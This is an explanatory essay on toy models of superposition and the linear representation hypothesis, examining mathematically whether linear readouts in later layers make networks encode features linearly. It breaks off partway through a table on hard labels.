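# Why linear downstream readouts favor linearly encoded features in toy models of superposition

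## The toy model and the argument about later layers

A toy model of superposition is a small neural network trained to compress a long list of numbers, most of them zero, into a shorter list and then reconstruct the original. Interpretability researchers build such models because they can decide beforehand what the network has to store, whereas they rarely know what a large language model stores. The best-known example is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper also popularised the linear representation hypothesis, a wider claim that real networks store concepts as directions in a space of activations. One argument for this hypothesis is that later layers receive their input through linear maps, so they could make little use of a concept stored in any other form.

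Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of the work they surveyed uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify applying linear tools to a network's activations.

### Features, weighted sums and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output, and it produces a list of m numbers, the m-dimensional vector h. Each unit (neuron) in the next layer multiplies every entry of h by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and usually applies an activation function to the total. These toy models use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit of this kind is a *reader* of h, and its output depends on h only through that one weighted sum.

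A *feature* is a quantity that the network has to store, for instance how strongly an image shows a floppy ear, or whether a word refers to Martin Luther King. Its value x_i is zero when the feature is inactive. With n features in all, the map from their values to h is the *code*, and the part of the network that computes it is the *encoder*. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if

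h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n,

where each W_i is a fixed vector, the direction of feature i. The features themselves may depend on pixels or words in a very nonlinear way. Only the step from features to h has to be linear.

Whether the evidence supports the hypothesis therefore depends on which quantities one counts as features. A network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello is an example. Researchers tried to recover the state of the board from its hidden vectors with linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted after training. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. Neel Nanda, who found this, describes it in a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to the web version of their paper. He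 notes that the network plays both colours, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for it to track.

An m-dimensional space can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, a model stores more than m features in that space, so some of their directions are not perpendicular. This causes *interference*, where a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

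### The model of 2022

The training data are synthetic. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1; otherwise its value is 0. (Elhage and colleagues write S for the probability of a zero, so p = 1 − S.) They chose small values of p because many features of images and text seem to occur rarely. They admit that the choice of a uniform distribution was arbitrary.

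The network has two lines:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and m is smaller than n. Column i is the direction W_i. The second line uses the same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, so each output unit reads h along the direction of its own feature. Multiplying out the two lines gives, for output i,

x′_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i ).

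The first term is the feature itself, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference. The bias b_i has two uses: it lets the network return the average value of a feature that has no direction at all, and, when negative, it pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where ReLU deletes them. Training minimises the squared error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

in which the importance I_i says how much a mistake on feature i costs.

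The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the intuition for using the same table twice. If the n directions were perpendicular and of length 1, Wᵀ would restore x perfectly. They cannot all be perpendicular when n is greater than m, but Wᵀ should come close if they are nearly so. Sharing the table also removes half the weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count the shared table as one of two built-in choices on the reading side. The other is the form of the reader, a weighted sum with a bias and a ReLU.

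The smallest instructive case has five features of unequal importance, two hidden dimensions and fifteen adjustable parameters. Elhage and colleagues trained it at three levels of sparsity, set by the probability p that a feature is active. When every feature is always active (p = 1), the model represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three. At p = 0.2, it represents the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it represents all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

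Suppose all arrows have length 1 and the biases are zero. In an opposite pair W_1·W_2 = −1, so if feature 1 is active alone with value 0.8, the reader of feature 2 receives −0.8, ReLU turns it into 0, and both readings are right. If both features are active, with values 0.8 and 0.5, they partly cancel, and the readers return 0.3 and 0. At p = 0.2, both are active on 4 percent of inputs and exactly one is active on 32 percent. In the pentagon, directions two steps apart have a product of about −0.81, and ReLU again sets the negative readings to 0, but neighbours have a product of about +0.31. A single active feature with value 1 therefore produces false readings of 0.31 at both neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove them, but it would also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

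Larger versions of the model behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues tried 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, and in both cases the network stored more features, in overlapping directions, as p fell. Without the ReLU on the output, the network stores only the m most important features at every sparsity. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. There is little reason to doubt these results, but it is less clear what they are evidence for.

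### Three reasons for expecting linear features

Elhage and colleagues give three reasons why networks seem to have linear representations. One is that pattern matching naturally produces linear features. A neuron whose weights form a template fires more strongly the better the input fits the template, so its activity scales with the feature. Another is statistical efficiency. If each feature has its own direction, a network built from linear maps may generalise from the cases it has seen to distant ones, which a network that learns each region of the input separately could not do. They take this point largely from earlier work by Yoshua Bengio.

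The remaining reason *Toy Models of Superposition* gives is that linear features are "linearly accessible" to later layers. A neuron in the next layer can select a linear feature with its weights, and the feature will then consistently excite or inhibit that neuron. If the network stored the feature nonlinearly, the neuron could not do this in a single step. The other two reasons, pattern matching and statistical efficiency, concern how a layer writes a feature and how a network learns from limited data, so either could be true even if accessibility did not matter.

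Elhage and colleagues make the accessibility point in a few sentences. Spelled out, with the steps they leave implicit, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A unit in the next layer has access to h only through a weighted sum and a bias, followed by an activation function.
2. If h is a linear representation, a suitable weighted sum returns the value of a feature, give or take some interference.
3. If the network stores the feature in some other way, no weighted sum returns its value, and the network needs further layers to decode the feature before it can compute with it.
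4. Those layers cost more than the other code saves.
5. Training finds codes that avoid this cost.
6. Therefore trained networks store their features linearly.

Premise 1 describes an ordinary layer. Premise 2 follows from algebra when the feature directions are perpendicular, but it can fail badly once features share dimensions. Take two yes-or-no features in a single dimension, with h = x_1 + 2x_2. The four combinations give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h determines both features, and the code is linear by the definition above. But x_1 is 0, 1, 0 and 1 at those four values of h, and no multiple of h plus a constant gives that pattern. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* offers a code much like this one (small activations for a cat, larger ones for a dog) as an example of what would make the linear representation hypothesis false. With yes-or-no features, such a code need not make it false.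 The code above is a linear representation, but it lacks *linear accessibility*, the property that a weighted sum of h returns a feature's value to a stated accuracy.

Premise 3 is also too strong. A linear readout can recover x_1 and x_2 exactly from the code h = (x_1, x_2, x_1x_2), although h is not a sum of two scaled directions. If we count the product as a third feature, h is a sum of three scaled directions, which is the same point as in the Othello example.

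The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, because premises 1 to 3 are about how later layers use features, while the conclusion is about which representations form. The support for these two premises is thin. Elhage and colleagues say their intuition is that nonlinear representations are generally inefficient. In an appendix, where they also construct a small nonlinear code, they add that such codes are probably hard for gradient descent to learn and probably need too many neurons to be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues describe a closely related proposal, that networks may prefer to retrieve information with little computation, as "largely speculative". They also distinguish two claims that researchers tend to conflate, that a feature becomes linearly decodable in a layer and that later computation uses it.

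Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to do without them in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that transformers, the architecture of most language models, must have linear structure because they pass information through linear maps, such as the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for every possible next token. According to their main theorem, any feature that such a map decodes must occupy a subspace that stays the same in every context. The proof is short. The decoded quantity is a weighted sum w·h, where h is the hidden vector, so two hidden vectors that give the same result can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. But the theorem covers only what they call communicable features, and their definition already requires that a linear map recover the feature, or some function of it. The theorem doesn't cover features that the network stores in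 another form and decodes over several layers, and premises 4 and 5 were about whether training produces such features.

### The encoder is linear by assumption

The toy model cannot settle that question either, because its encoder is linear by definition. With h = Wx, the hidden vector is x_1W_1 + … + x_nW_n whatever numbers W contains. This holds for the pentagon, the opposite pairs, and the random weights before training. Replacing the output layer with a deep network, or training W on an unrelated task, would still leave the code linear, so the code's linearity is no evidence about the output layer's effect.

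Training decides only which features get a direction, how long the feature vectors are, and what angles they make. The model therefore tests how linear codes share dimensions, not whether linear readouts cause features to be encoded linearly. The encoder could not express most alternatives to a linear code. For example, *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* describes a neuron whose activation signals a cat when its whole-number part is odd and a dog when it is even. Under h = Wx, doubling every feature value doubles h, so an activation of 3, which signals a cat, would become 6, which signals a dog.

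Elhage and colleagues explain that they write the encoder as a linear map because the superposition hypothesis suggests that each feature corresponds to a direction. Their appendix states that the paper "focuses on the assumption that representations are linear", and their list of open questions includes whether models can make effective use of nonlinear representations. The pentagon doesn't answer that question, because the toy model's encoder is linear by assumption.

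*Toy Models of Superposition* comes closest to testing this argument with a variant that has a ReLU in the encoder, h = ReLU(Wx). The network got no benefit from the extra ReLU. When the hidden layer had a bias, training made all the biases positive, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU changes nothing. Without a bias, but with enough features, the network imitated a bias by averaging over many features. I think this is only a weak hint that a linear code suits the task, partly because a single ReLU is a small departure from linearity and the readout still shared its weights with the encoder.

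A real test would start with an encoder that can compute any function of x, so that a linear code could fail to appear. Shi and colleagues note that related toy models vary the loss, the feature distribution or the activation function, but their list does not include the encoder.

The loss also makes easy readout part of the task, because squared error on the features themselves requires each output unit to return one feature's value. Real layers mostly have to compute something new from their features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a study from Redwood Research, draws this contrast. Its network sums the outputs of the nonlinear layer before computing the loss, so it has to perform a nonlinear computation, while the model of Elhage and colleagues only has to compress a vector and recover it.

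The activation function after the weighted sum determines which interference a reader can discard, and the Redwood researchers found that the pattern of stored and dropped features varies considerably between functions. Sparsity determines how often features collide, through p and k, the number of features active at once. The last part to vary is depth, since premise 3 is about a single step and a reader with several layers has more than one.

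Elhage and colleagues suggest investigating their open question by training autoencoders (networks that reproduce their own input) on random uncorrelated data, with several layers on each side of a very narrow hidden layer. The added layers would both let the encoder compute nonlinear codes and give the reader more layers to decode them. If such a network learned a nonlinear code, that would show that training can find one. Testing whether linear reading discourages such codes would also require training the same encoder with a one-layer reader and comparing the two.

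## What a neuron in the next layer can read in one step

Under premise 3, a later layer cannot compute with a nonlinearly stored feature until additional layers have decoded it. Whether that is true depends on what one neuron can compute from h.

A neuron in the next layer with weights w, bias b and activation function σ computes σ(w·h + b) from the hidden vector h. Along any straight line through the hidden space, the weighted sum steadily rises, steadily falls or stays constant, and ReLU never turns a larger sum into a smaller output. So if three hidden vectors lie on a line, the neuron's output at the middle one is never higher than both of the other outputs or lower than both.

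The smallest case where this causes trouble has one hidden dimension. Let h take the values −1, 0 and 1, and let a feature be on (value 1) only when h = 0. Suppose a reader's error is at most ε at all three values. Its output is then at most ε at h = −1 and h = 1, so it is also at most ε at h = 0, where it should be at least 1 − ε. Therefore ε must be at least 1/2. A reader that ignores h and always returns 1/2 already achieves this error, so no single reader can do better than a constant guess, even though h fully determines whether the feature is on.

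Two neurons and one more layer solve the problem:

1 − ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h).

One neuron returns 1 only at h = 1, the other returns 1 only at h = −1, and subtracting both from 1 leaves a value of 1 only at h = 0. The subtraction is itself a weighted sum, which a unit in the following layer can take. A single neuron would not be enough, because a constant plus a multiple of its output would still only rise or only fall with h. (It would be enough if the following layer also received h directly, as in networks with skip connections, because 1 + h − 2ReLU(h) gives 0, 1 and 0.)

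A feature is available "in a single step", as Elhage and colleagues put it, if one unit of the form σ(w·h + b) returns it. No single unit does this in the three-value example, where decoding the feature takes two neurons and delays its use by one layer.

The network doesn't always have to pay that price in full. Suppose it needs to know only whether the middle-value feature and another yes-or-no feature y are both on, and that y has a hidden dimension of its own. Then

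ReLU(h + 2y − 1) − 2ReLU(h + y − 1)

is 1 when h = 0 and y = 1, and 0 in the other five cases. If a weighted sum returned the middle-value feature, one neuron would do this job. Here it takes two, in the same layer, and neither of them isolates the feature. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value. Premise 3 therefore overstates the cost of a nonlinear code in this case, where the cost is one extra neuron and no extra layer.

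### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The accessibility argument joins two separate properties of linear features: a reader can select one with its weights, and the feature then affects the reader consistently. If h = x_1W_1 + … + x_nW_n, the weighted sum inside a reader is

w·h + b = (w·W_1)x_1 + … + (w·W_n)x_n + b.

Because the code is linear, raising x_i by 1 always changes the neuron's weighted sum w·h by w·W_i, regardless of the other features' values. To select feature i, the neuron also needs weights whose dot products with all the other features' directions are close to zero, and such weights may not exist. For example, if h = x_1 + 2x_2, raising x_1 by 1 always adds 1 to h, but no multiple of h equals x_1 for all values of x_2.

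Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, quote the passage in which Elhage and colleagues make this argument as a case where two claims have passed for one. They split the linear representation hypothesis accordingly. *Linear representation* is the sum of fixed directions above. *Linear accessibility*, in the notation used here, means that there is a vector r_i for each feature with

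|r_i·h − x_i| < ε

for every input in a stated set, usually all inputs with at most k active features. Linear representation restricts the encoder, while linear accessibility restricts the reader. The vector r_i, which they call a probe vector, need not point in the same direction as W_i.

Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular although suitable probe vectors read both features perfectly. The following coordinates have this property:

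W_cat = (1, 0) and W_happy = (1, 1),

r_cat = (1, −1) and r_happy = (0, 1).

The two feature directions are 45 degrees apart, but r_cat is perpendicular to W_happy and r_happy is perpendicular to W_cat. Each probe vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction. For a text with cat = 0.8 and happy = 0.5, the hidden vector is (1.3, 0.5). The cat reading is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 and the happy reading is 0.5, so both are correct. The 2022 toy model shares one table of weights between encoder and output, so it would use W_cat to read cat and get 1.3 before its bias.

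Exact readings of this kind are possible only when there are at least as many dimensions as features. Reading n unrestricted features exactly requires the products r_i·W_j to form an n-by-n table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which vectors in m dimensions cannot produce when n is greater than m. Readings from a code in superposition therefore contain some error, and the number of dimensions needed to keep it small depends on how many features are active together.

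Garg and colleagues also show that the angles between feature directions are weak evidence about accessibility. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, with one vector c_i for each feature and two extra vectors, e and f. Feature i's direction can then be, for example, W_i = c_i + 3e, and its probe vector r_i = c_i + 3f. Any two feature directions are almost parallel, with a cosine of about 0.9, and so are any two probe vectors. The cosine between a feature's direction and its own probe vector is only about 0.1. The readings are still accurate because each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the *other features'* directions. The large component that those directions share lies along e, and every probe vector is nearly perpendicular to e.

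The drawback of this arrangement is that longer probe vectors pick up more noise, and all of these vectors have a length of about 3.2. Shi and colleagues allow h to contain noise that the features don't account for. If that noise is equally strong in all directions, it adds ten times as much variance to each reading as it would with a probe vector of length 1. Garg and colleagues prove that the odd geometry disappears if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small. A feature's direction and its probe vector then nearly coincide, and the directions of different features are nearly perpendicular. In the toy model, a feature's direction and its probe vector coincide because of the shared table, so the shapes the model learns, such as the pentagon, partly reflect that design choice.

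Lee and colleagues describe a similar division elsewhere in the literature. In the "measurement" version of the hypothesis, a linear probe can measure a concept, and in the "intervention" version, adding a vector to h can change the concept. Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two versions coincide under a suitable rule for measuring angles, for concepts defined by pairs such as "king" and "queen". But their proof covers only the last layer, just before the map that scores the possible next tokens, while the argument about downstream readouts also concerns every earlier layer.

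Garg and colleagues assume a linear code and ask when a readout can access its features. The argument here instead starts from linear readouts and concludes that the code is linear. Garg and colleagues leave open when features in a nonlinear representation can be accessed linearly. They remark that an answer would show whether earlier layers can arrange features in subtler ways without making them hard to access.

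Without further conditions, linear accessibility does not imply a linear encoding. The code (x_1, x_2, x_1x_2) was one counterexample, since the readers can give the nonlinear third coordinate zero weight. A code can also be nonlinear without an extra coordinate. Suppose a single feature x, with values between 0 and 1, has the code h = x + 0.05 sin(20x). The encoder is nonlinear, but h itself is a linear reading of x with an error of at most 0.05. Linear accessibility therefore allows any nonlinearity in the parts of the code that the readers give zero weight, and elsewhere allows nonlinearity that keeps the readings within their error tolerance.

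### Separable, ε-readable and ReLU-readable features

To judge how much a linear readout requires of a code, we need a more exact definition of "readable". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions for yes-or-no features. The short names below are not from the paper.

- A feature is *separable* if there is a vector r for which r·h is lower on every input where the feature is off than on any input where it is on. A flat boundary (a hyperplane) then divides the two groups of hidden vectors.
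- A set of features is *ε-readable* if each feature has a weighted sum r_i·h, plus a bias, that stays within ε of the feature's value on every input. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) still uses this definition.
- A set of features is *ReLU-readable* with error ε if a layer with one ReLU neuron per feature returns the whole list of feature values with an average error below ε. The error for one input is the distance between the correct list and the returned list.

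If ε is at most 1/2, every ε-readable feature is separable, because the boundary can go where the reading equals 1/2. The middle-value feature is not even separable. A feature that is on at h = 1 and off at h = −1 and h = 0 is separable, but every weighted sum misreads it by at least 1/4 at one of those values. The three readings are evenly spaced, so if those at −1 and 0 are both within ε of zero, the reading at 1 must be below 3ε. It must also be above 1 − ε, which is impossible if ε is 1/4 or less. The best weighted sum is h/2 + 1/4, which gives −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. A ReLU makes an exact reading possible, because ReLU(h) gives 0, 0 and 1.

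The ReLU makes the reading more accurate in this case, but it cannot make an inseparable feature separable. Garg and colleagues prove this for any activation function that preserves order. If σ(w·h + b) is higher on all the "on" inputs than on all the "off" inputs, then so is w·h.

The definitions also differ in how they treat rare failures. Take two independent yes-or-no features in opposite directions, h = x_1 − x_2. Since h is 0 whether both features are on or both are off, no reader can tell these cases apart, and the features are not ε-readable for any ε below 1/2. But the readers ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are wrong only when both features are on, which has probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that these readers explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95 percent at p = 0.05. The best weighted sum without a ReLU explains 50 percent, however rare the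 features are. Since training in the toy model minimises an average error, its features can be readable in the ReLU sense even when they fail the stricter ε-readability test.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice between two probabilistic error measures can affect how many dimensions are needed. In a single layer of threshold units that computes logical gates from randomly directed, overlapping features, making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish can require more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. Many outputs depend on the same readings, so they can fail together. For example, if 10,000 outputs fail together once in 1,000 cases, all of them are correct 99.9 percent of the time, but the expected number of errors is 10 per case.

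### Why ε-readable features combine

Hänni and colleagues prefer the ε-readable definition because a network has to compute with its features as well as recover them. Suppose that two weighted sums u and v are within ε of the yes-or-no features x_1 and x_2, with ε below 1/2. Then t = u + v − 1 is also a weighted sum of h plus a constant, so one neuron can compute it in a single step. It is close to −1 when neither feature is on, 0 when exactly one is on, and 1 when both are. This gives

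x_1 AND x_2 ≈ ReLU(t)

x_1 OR x_2 ≈ 1 − ReLU(−t),

each with an error below 2ε. With ε = 0.1, readings of 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.85 for the AND, where the right answer is 1. If only x_1 is on and the readings are 1.08 and 0.08, the AND comes out as 0.16 instead of 0. Hänni and colleagues state the general result, that a two-neuron layer makes both the AND and the OR readable, with a brief proof sketch; the formulas above are a direct way to obtain it. Because the error can double at every gate, their deeper networks alternate layers of gates with layers that correct errors.

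The same two neurons also solve the three-value problem. If t encodes two features as x_1 + x_2 − 1, it takes its middle value when exactly one of them is on (XOR). The quantity 1 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) is close to 1 in that case and close to 0 otherwise. Because XOR corresponds to the middle value, a single neuron can compute AND from t but not XOR.

Features that are only separable offer no such guarantee, because inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, h can be any point (h_1, h_2) in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is on when h_1 is positive and the other when h_2 is positive, so each is separable by its own coordinate. If h_2 stays at 1 while h_1 moves from −0.001 to 0.001, the AND changes from off to on. A reading accurate to within 0.1 would have to rise by at least 0.8 over that distance of 0.002, which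 requires a slope of at least 400. The same change can happen over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite slope is enough. Any given ReLU layer followed by a weighted sum has a maximum slope, so it cannot make the AND ε-readable for any ε below 1/2. The same argument with h_2 held at −1 applies to the OR.

Hänni and colleagues claim more than this, namely that after any ReLU layer the AND and the OR in this example are not even separable. That claim is wrong for the example they give. Three neurons compute

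ReLU(h_1) − ReLU(−h_1) − ReLU(h_1 − h_2) = min(h_1, h_2),

which is positive exactly when both coordinates are positive, so a hyperplane does separate the AND after the layer. Replacing the min by h_1 + ReLU(h_2 − h_1), which is the larger of the two coordinates, does the same for the OR.

The claim becomes true if the second feature counts as on when h_2 is positive or zero. The AND is then off at (0, 0.5) but on at some points arbitrarily close to it, and on at (0.5, 0) but off at some points arbitrarily close to it. If a continuous score put every "off" case below every "on" case, it would have to be at least as high at (0, 0.5) as at (0.5, 0), which contradicts the requirement that it be lower at (0, 0.5). No continuous network of any depth can produce such a score, so this limit isn't specific to reading in one step.

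In practice the gap between the two groups matters more than points exactly on the boundary. If h_1 never comes within δ of zero, the difference

ReLU((h_1 + δ)/2δ) − ReLU((h_1 − δ)/2δ)

turns the first feature into an exact 0 or 1, and two more neurons do the same for the second. The following layer can then compute the AND as before. The cost is an extra layer with weights of size 1/(2δ), which is 500 for δ = 0.001. A probe's classification accuracy, like the 99 percent in the Othello experiments, does not reveal this cost. It measures how often hidden vectors fall on the correct side of a boundary, and a network may still be unable to compute much with the feature in the next layer.

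Researchers who find an ε-readable feature also cannot infer from this alone that training arranged it for later layers to read. Hänni and colleagues prove that, with probability close to 1, a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse input features ε-readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy model trained to compute such ANDs, reports a similar pattern of readout weights when the first layer is frozen at random values. Hänni and colleagues conclude that linear probes may detect concepts that a network never uses.

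## The linear map and the loss when the encoder is unrestricted

Although random layers can also make features readable, the accessibility argument could still be right that training prefers linear codes when the readers are linear. To check this, let the encoder be any function of x, and let the readers be weighted sums with a bias and no activation function. Together they return

x′ = Vh + c.

V is an n × m matrix with m < n. Row i contains the weights of reader i, and c contains the biases. Whether the best code is linear depends on the loss.

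### Squared error

Hold V and c fixed for the moment. As h varies, the readings Vh + c move over a flat m-dimensional surface in the space of feature values (a line if m = 1, a plane if m = 2), and they cannot leave it. An unrestricted encoder can choose h separately for every input, so the best code sends each x to the point on this surface with the smallest loss. For squared error this is the nearest point in the ordinary sense, the foot of the perpendicular from x. The error that remains is perpendicular to every column of V:

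Vᵀ(x − c − Vh) = 0,

and therefore

h = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − c) = V⁺(x − c).

V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V. The best code is thus a fixed table of numbers times x, plus a constant. The constant can move into the readers' biases, which leaves h = V⁺x, a linear representation in which column i of V⁺ is the direction of feature i. (The formula assumes that no column of V is a weighted sum of the others. If one is, h can change in some directions without affecting any reading, and there the code can be as nonlinear as it likes at no cost.)

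The derivation treats one input at a time, so it holds for any sparsity and any correlations between features. If the features have unequal importances I_i, the best code is still linear and equals (VᵀDV)⁻¹VᵀD(x − c), where D is the diagonal matrix with entries I_i.

The best V and c give the flat surface that lies closest to the data on average. Principal component analysis finds this surface, which passes through the average input and extends in the m directions in which the data vary most. A linear encoder can achieve the minimum loss, so a more powerful one cannot lower it further.

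In the toy data the features are independent and each has variance p/3 − p²/4, so the best surface keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their trained model without the output ReLU, and the derivation shows that it doesn't depend on their encoder being linear. If all features are equally important, every choice of m perpendicular directions gives the same error, (n − m)(p/3 − p²/4). For example, arranging five features as a pentagon in two dimensions gives the same error as storing two features and dropping three.

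Training with squared error only weakly discourages small nonlinearities in the code, because the penalty grows with the square of the deviation. If the encoder adds a deviation d(x) to the best h, the loss on that input rises by ‖Vd(x)‖², by Pythagoras' theorem. For the earlier code h = x + 0.05 sin(20x), with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reader that returns h unchanged, the sine term adds about 0.0012 to the average squared error, or 1.5 percent of the feature's variance.

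If the readers have to return some target y(x) instead of x, as in most real layers, the same steps give

h = V⁺(y(x) − c),

which is linear in y and as nonlinear in x as y is. Suppose two readers have to return x_1 AND x_2 and x_1 XOR x_2 for yes-or-no features, and h has two dimensions. One best code is simply h = (AND, XOR). It sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the point (0, 1), so nobody can recover x_1 from the hidden layer by any method. When the input leaves the target uncertain, squared error puts the average of the possible targets in the place of y(x).

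Linear readouts with squared error therefore favor a linear representation of whatever they output. In the toy model, the outputs are the input features, so the result appears to be about the input.

### A bound for any loss

Part of this result needs no assumption about the loss. Take two inputs x and z, and suppose that all readings are within ε of the correct feature values on four inputs: x, z, their sum x + z, and 0, where no feature is active. Define the gap

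g = h(x + z) − h(x) − h(z) + h(0),

which is zero for every pair of inputs if the code is linear. Reader i, with weights v_i, turns the gap into v_i·g, a sum of four readings with signs +, −, − and +. The four biases cancel, and so do the four correct values, since x_i + z_i − x_i − z_i + 0 = 0. Only the four errors remain, so

|v_i·g| ≤ 4ε.

If the readouts are exact, every readout of the gap g is zero. If the columns of V are also linearly independent, g itself must be zero. When the readouts must return y(x), the same subtraction gives the corresponding gap in y, to within 4ε.

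*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) treats additivity as the test of a linear representation, because a continuous map that is additive for all inputs must be linear. It applies this test to a trained image network by adding the network's hidden vectors for two pictures, such as an elephant and a pink ball, and comparing the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the vector for the combined picture significantly more than the similarity between the two separate pictures' vectors would predict (p < 10⁻⁵). The raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). The test is coarse because it measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths and can be high even if a substantial gap remains between them.

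The 4ε bound is trivial when reading is inaccurate. For example, a reader that always returns 1/2 is within 1/2 of any value between 0 and 1, so ε = 1/2 and the bound is 2. Readings between 0 and 1 can never produce a gap larger than 2.

Superposition makes errors of this size unavoidable if all combinations of features can occur. Because m is smaller than n, the n readings always satisfy a fixed equation a_1x′_1 + … + a_nx′_n = b, in which not all the a_i are zero. Let A be the sum of their absolute values. If each reading is within ε of a yes-or-no feature, then a_1x_1 + … + a_nx_n is within εA of b for every combination of features. The largest and smallest values of this sum differ by A, so 2εA must be at least A, and ε at least 1/2.

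### Three features in one hidden number

When the readers cannot all be accurate, the loss determines which errors the encoder should make. Suppose h is a single number, and the three readers, which estimate x_1, x_2 and x_3 respectively, each return h unchanged. The encoder can still be any function.

If the loss is squared error, the best h is the mean of the three values, which agrees with the pseudo-inverse formula. If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, the best h is the median. If it is the largest of the three errors, the best h is the midrange, halfway between the smallest value and the largest. Only the mean is additive. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have median 0, but their sum, (1, 1, 0), has median 1. All three have midrange 1/2, whereas an additive code would give the sum a value of 1.

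| Loss | Best h | h at (1, 0, 0) | h at (0, 1, 0) | h at (1, 1, 0) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Absolute error | median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case error | midrange | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

All three codes give h = 0 when no feature is active, so the gap is the value at (1, 1, 0) minus the other two. Only the mean is linear, although the readers are the same linear map in every row. (Three is the smallest number of features for which this happens. With two, the midrange equals the mean, and the mean is also one of the possible medians.)

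The example keeps the readers fixed, but training would normally adjust them too. Under absolute error with independent yes-or-no features, the median code has an average total error of 3p(1 − p). The linear code h = x_1, with the other two readers always returning 0, averages 2p. The median code is better at p = 1/2 (0.75 against 1), but the linear code is better when p is below 1/3. So absolute error allows a nonlinear optimum but doesn't guarantee one, and at the sparsities of the toy model the median code has a higher error than the linear one.

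### Cross-entropy and log-odds

Classifiers and language models mostly train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no answer, the model turns the reader's weighted sum s = v·h + c into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The average loss is lowest when this equals q, the true probability of "yes" given the input. Solving for s gives

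v·h + c = log(q/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of "yes". If the network matches the true probabilities, the log-odds must be a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, no matter how nonlinear the encoder is.

Cross-entropy can produce a different code from squared error on the same data. Suppose "yes" has log-odds of 0 when no clue is present, one clue (x_1) adds 1 to the log-odds, and another (x_2) adds 2. The probability of "yes" is 50 percent without clues, 73 percent with the weaker clue, 88 percent with the stronger one and 95 percent with both. With one hidden dimension, cross-entropy gives h = x_1 + 2x_2, up to scale and a constant, which is linear here because the clues add in log-odds. Squared error on the same yes-or-no labels makes the readout return the probability itself. The clues raise the probability by 23 and 38 points separately but by only 45 together,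 so that code is not additive.

A theorem about image classifiers relies on the same mechanism. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), by Reizinger and colleagues, assumes that a few hidden variables generate the data through an unknown nonlinear process. As Klindt and colleagues state the result, if a continuous encoder and a linear classifier together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, h must be a linear function of those variables. The encoder is otherwise unrestricted, so linear codes arise here even though it could have produced nonlinear ones.

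But the result depends heavily on assumptions about the data. The variables lie on a sphere, where Lee and colleagues describe their distribution as a von Mises–Fisher model, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve. The logarithm of that density is linear in position, so the log-odds between two classes are too, and a linear classifier that matches them makes h linear in position as well. Other data would give a different code. For example, if two equally common classes follow ordinary bell curves centered at zero with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their log-odds are log 2 − 3u²/8, where u is the hidden variable, so a linear readout requires h to encode u² rather than u. Klindt and colleagues also point out that the theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, so it does not cover superposition.

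### Hard labels

Often the input determines the answer, so the true probability is 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite h matches them. Cross-entropy can still get arbitrarily close to zero if every hidden vector lies on the correct side of each reader's hyperplane, because larger weights then make every answer more confident.

Here is a code for two yes-or-no features that takes advantage of this:

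| x_1, x_2 | h |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (−1, −1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, −1) |
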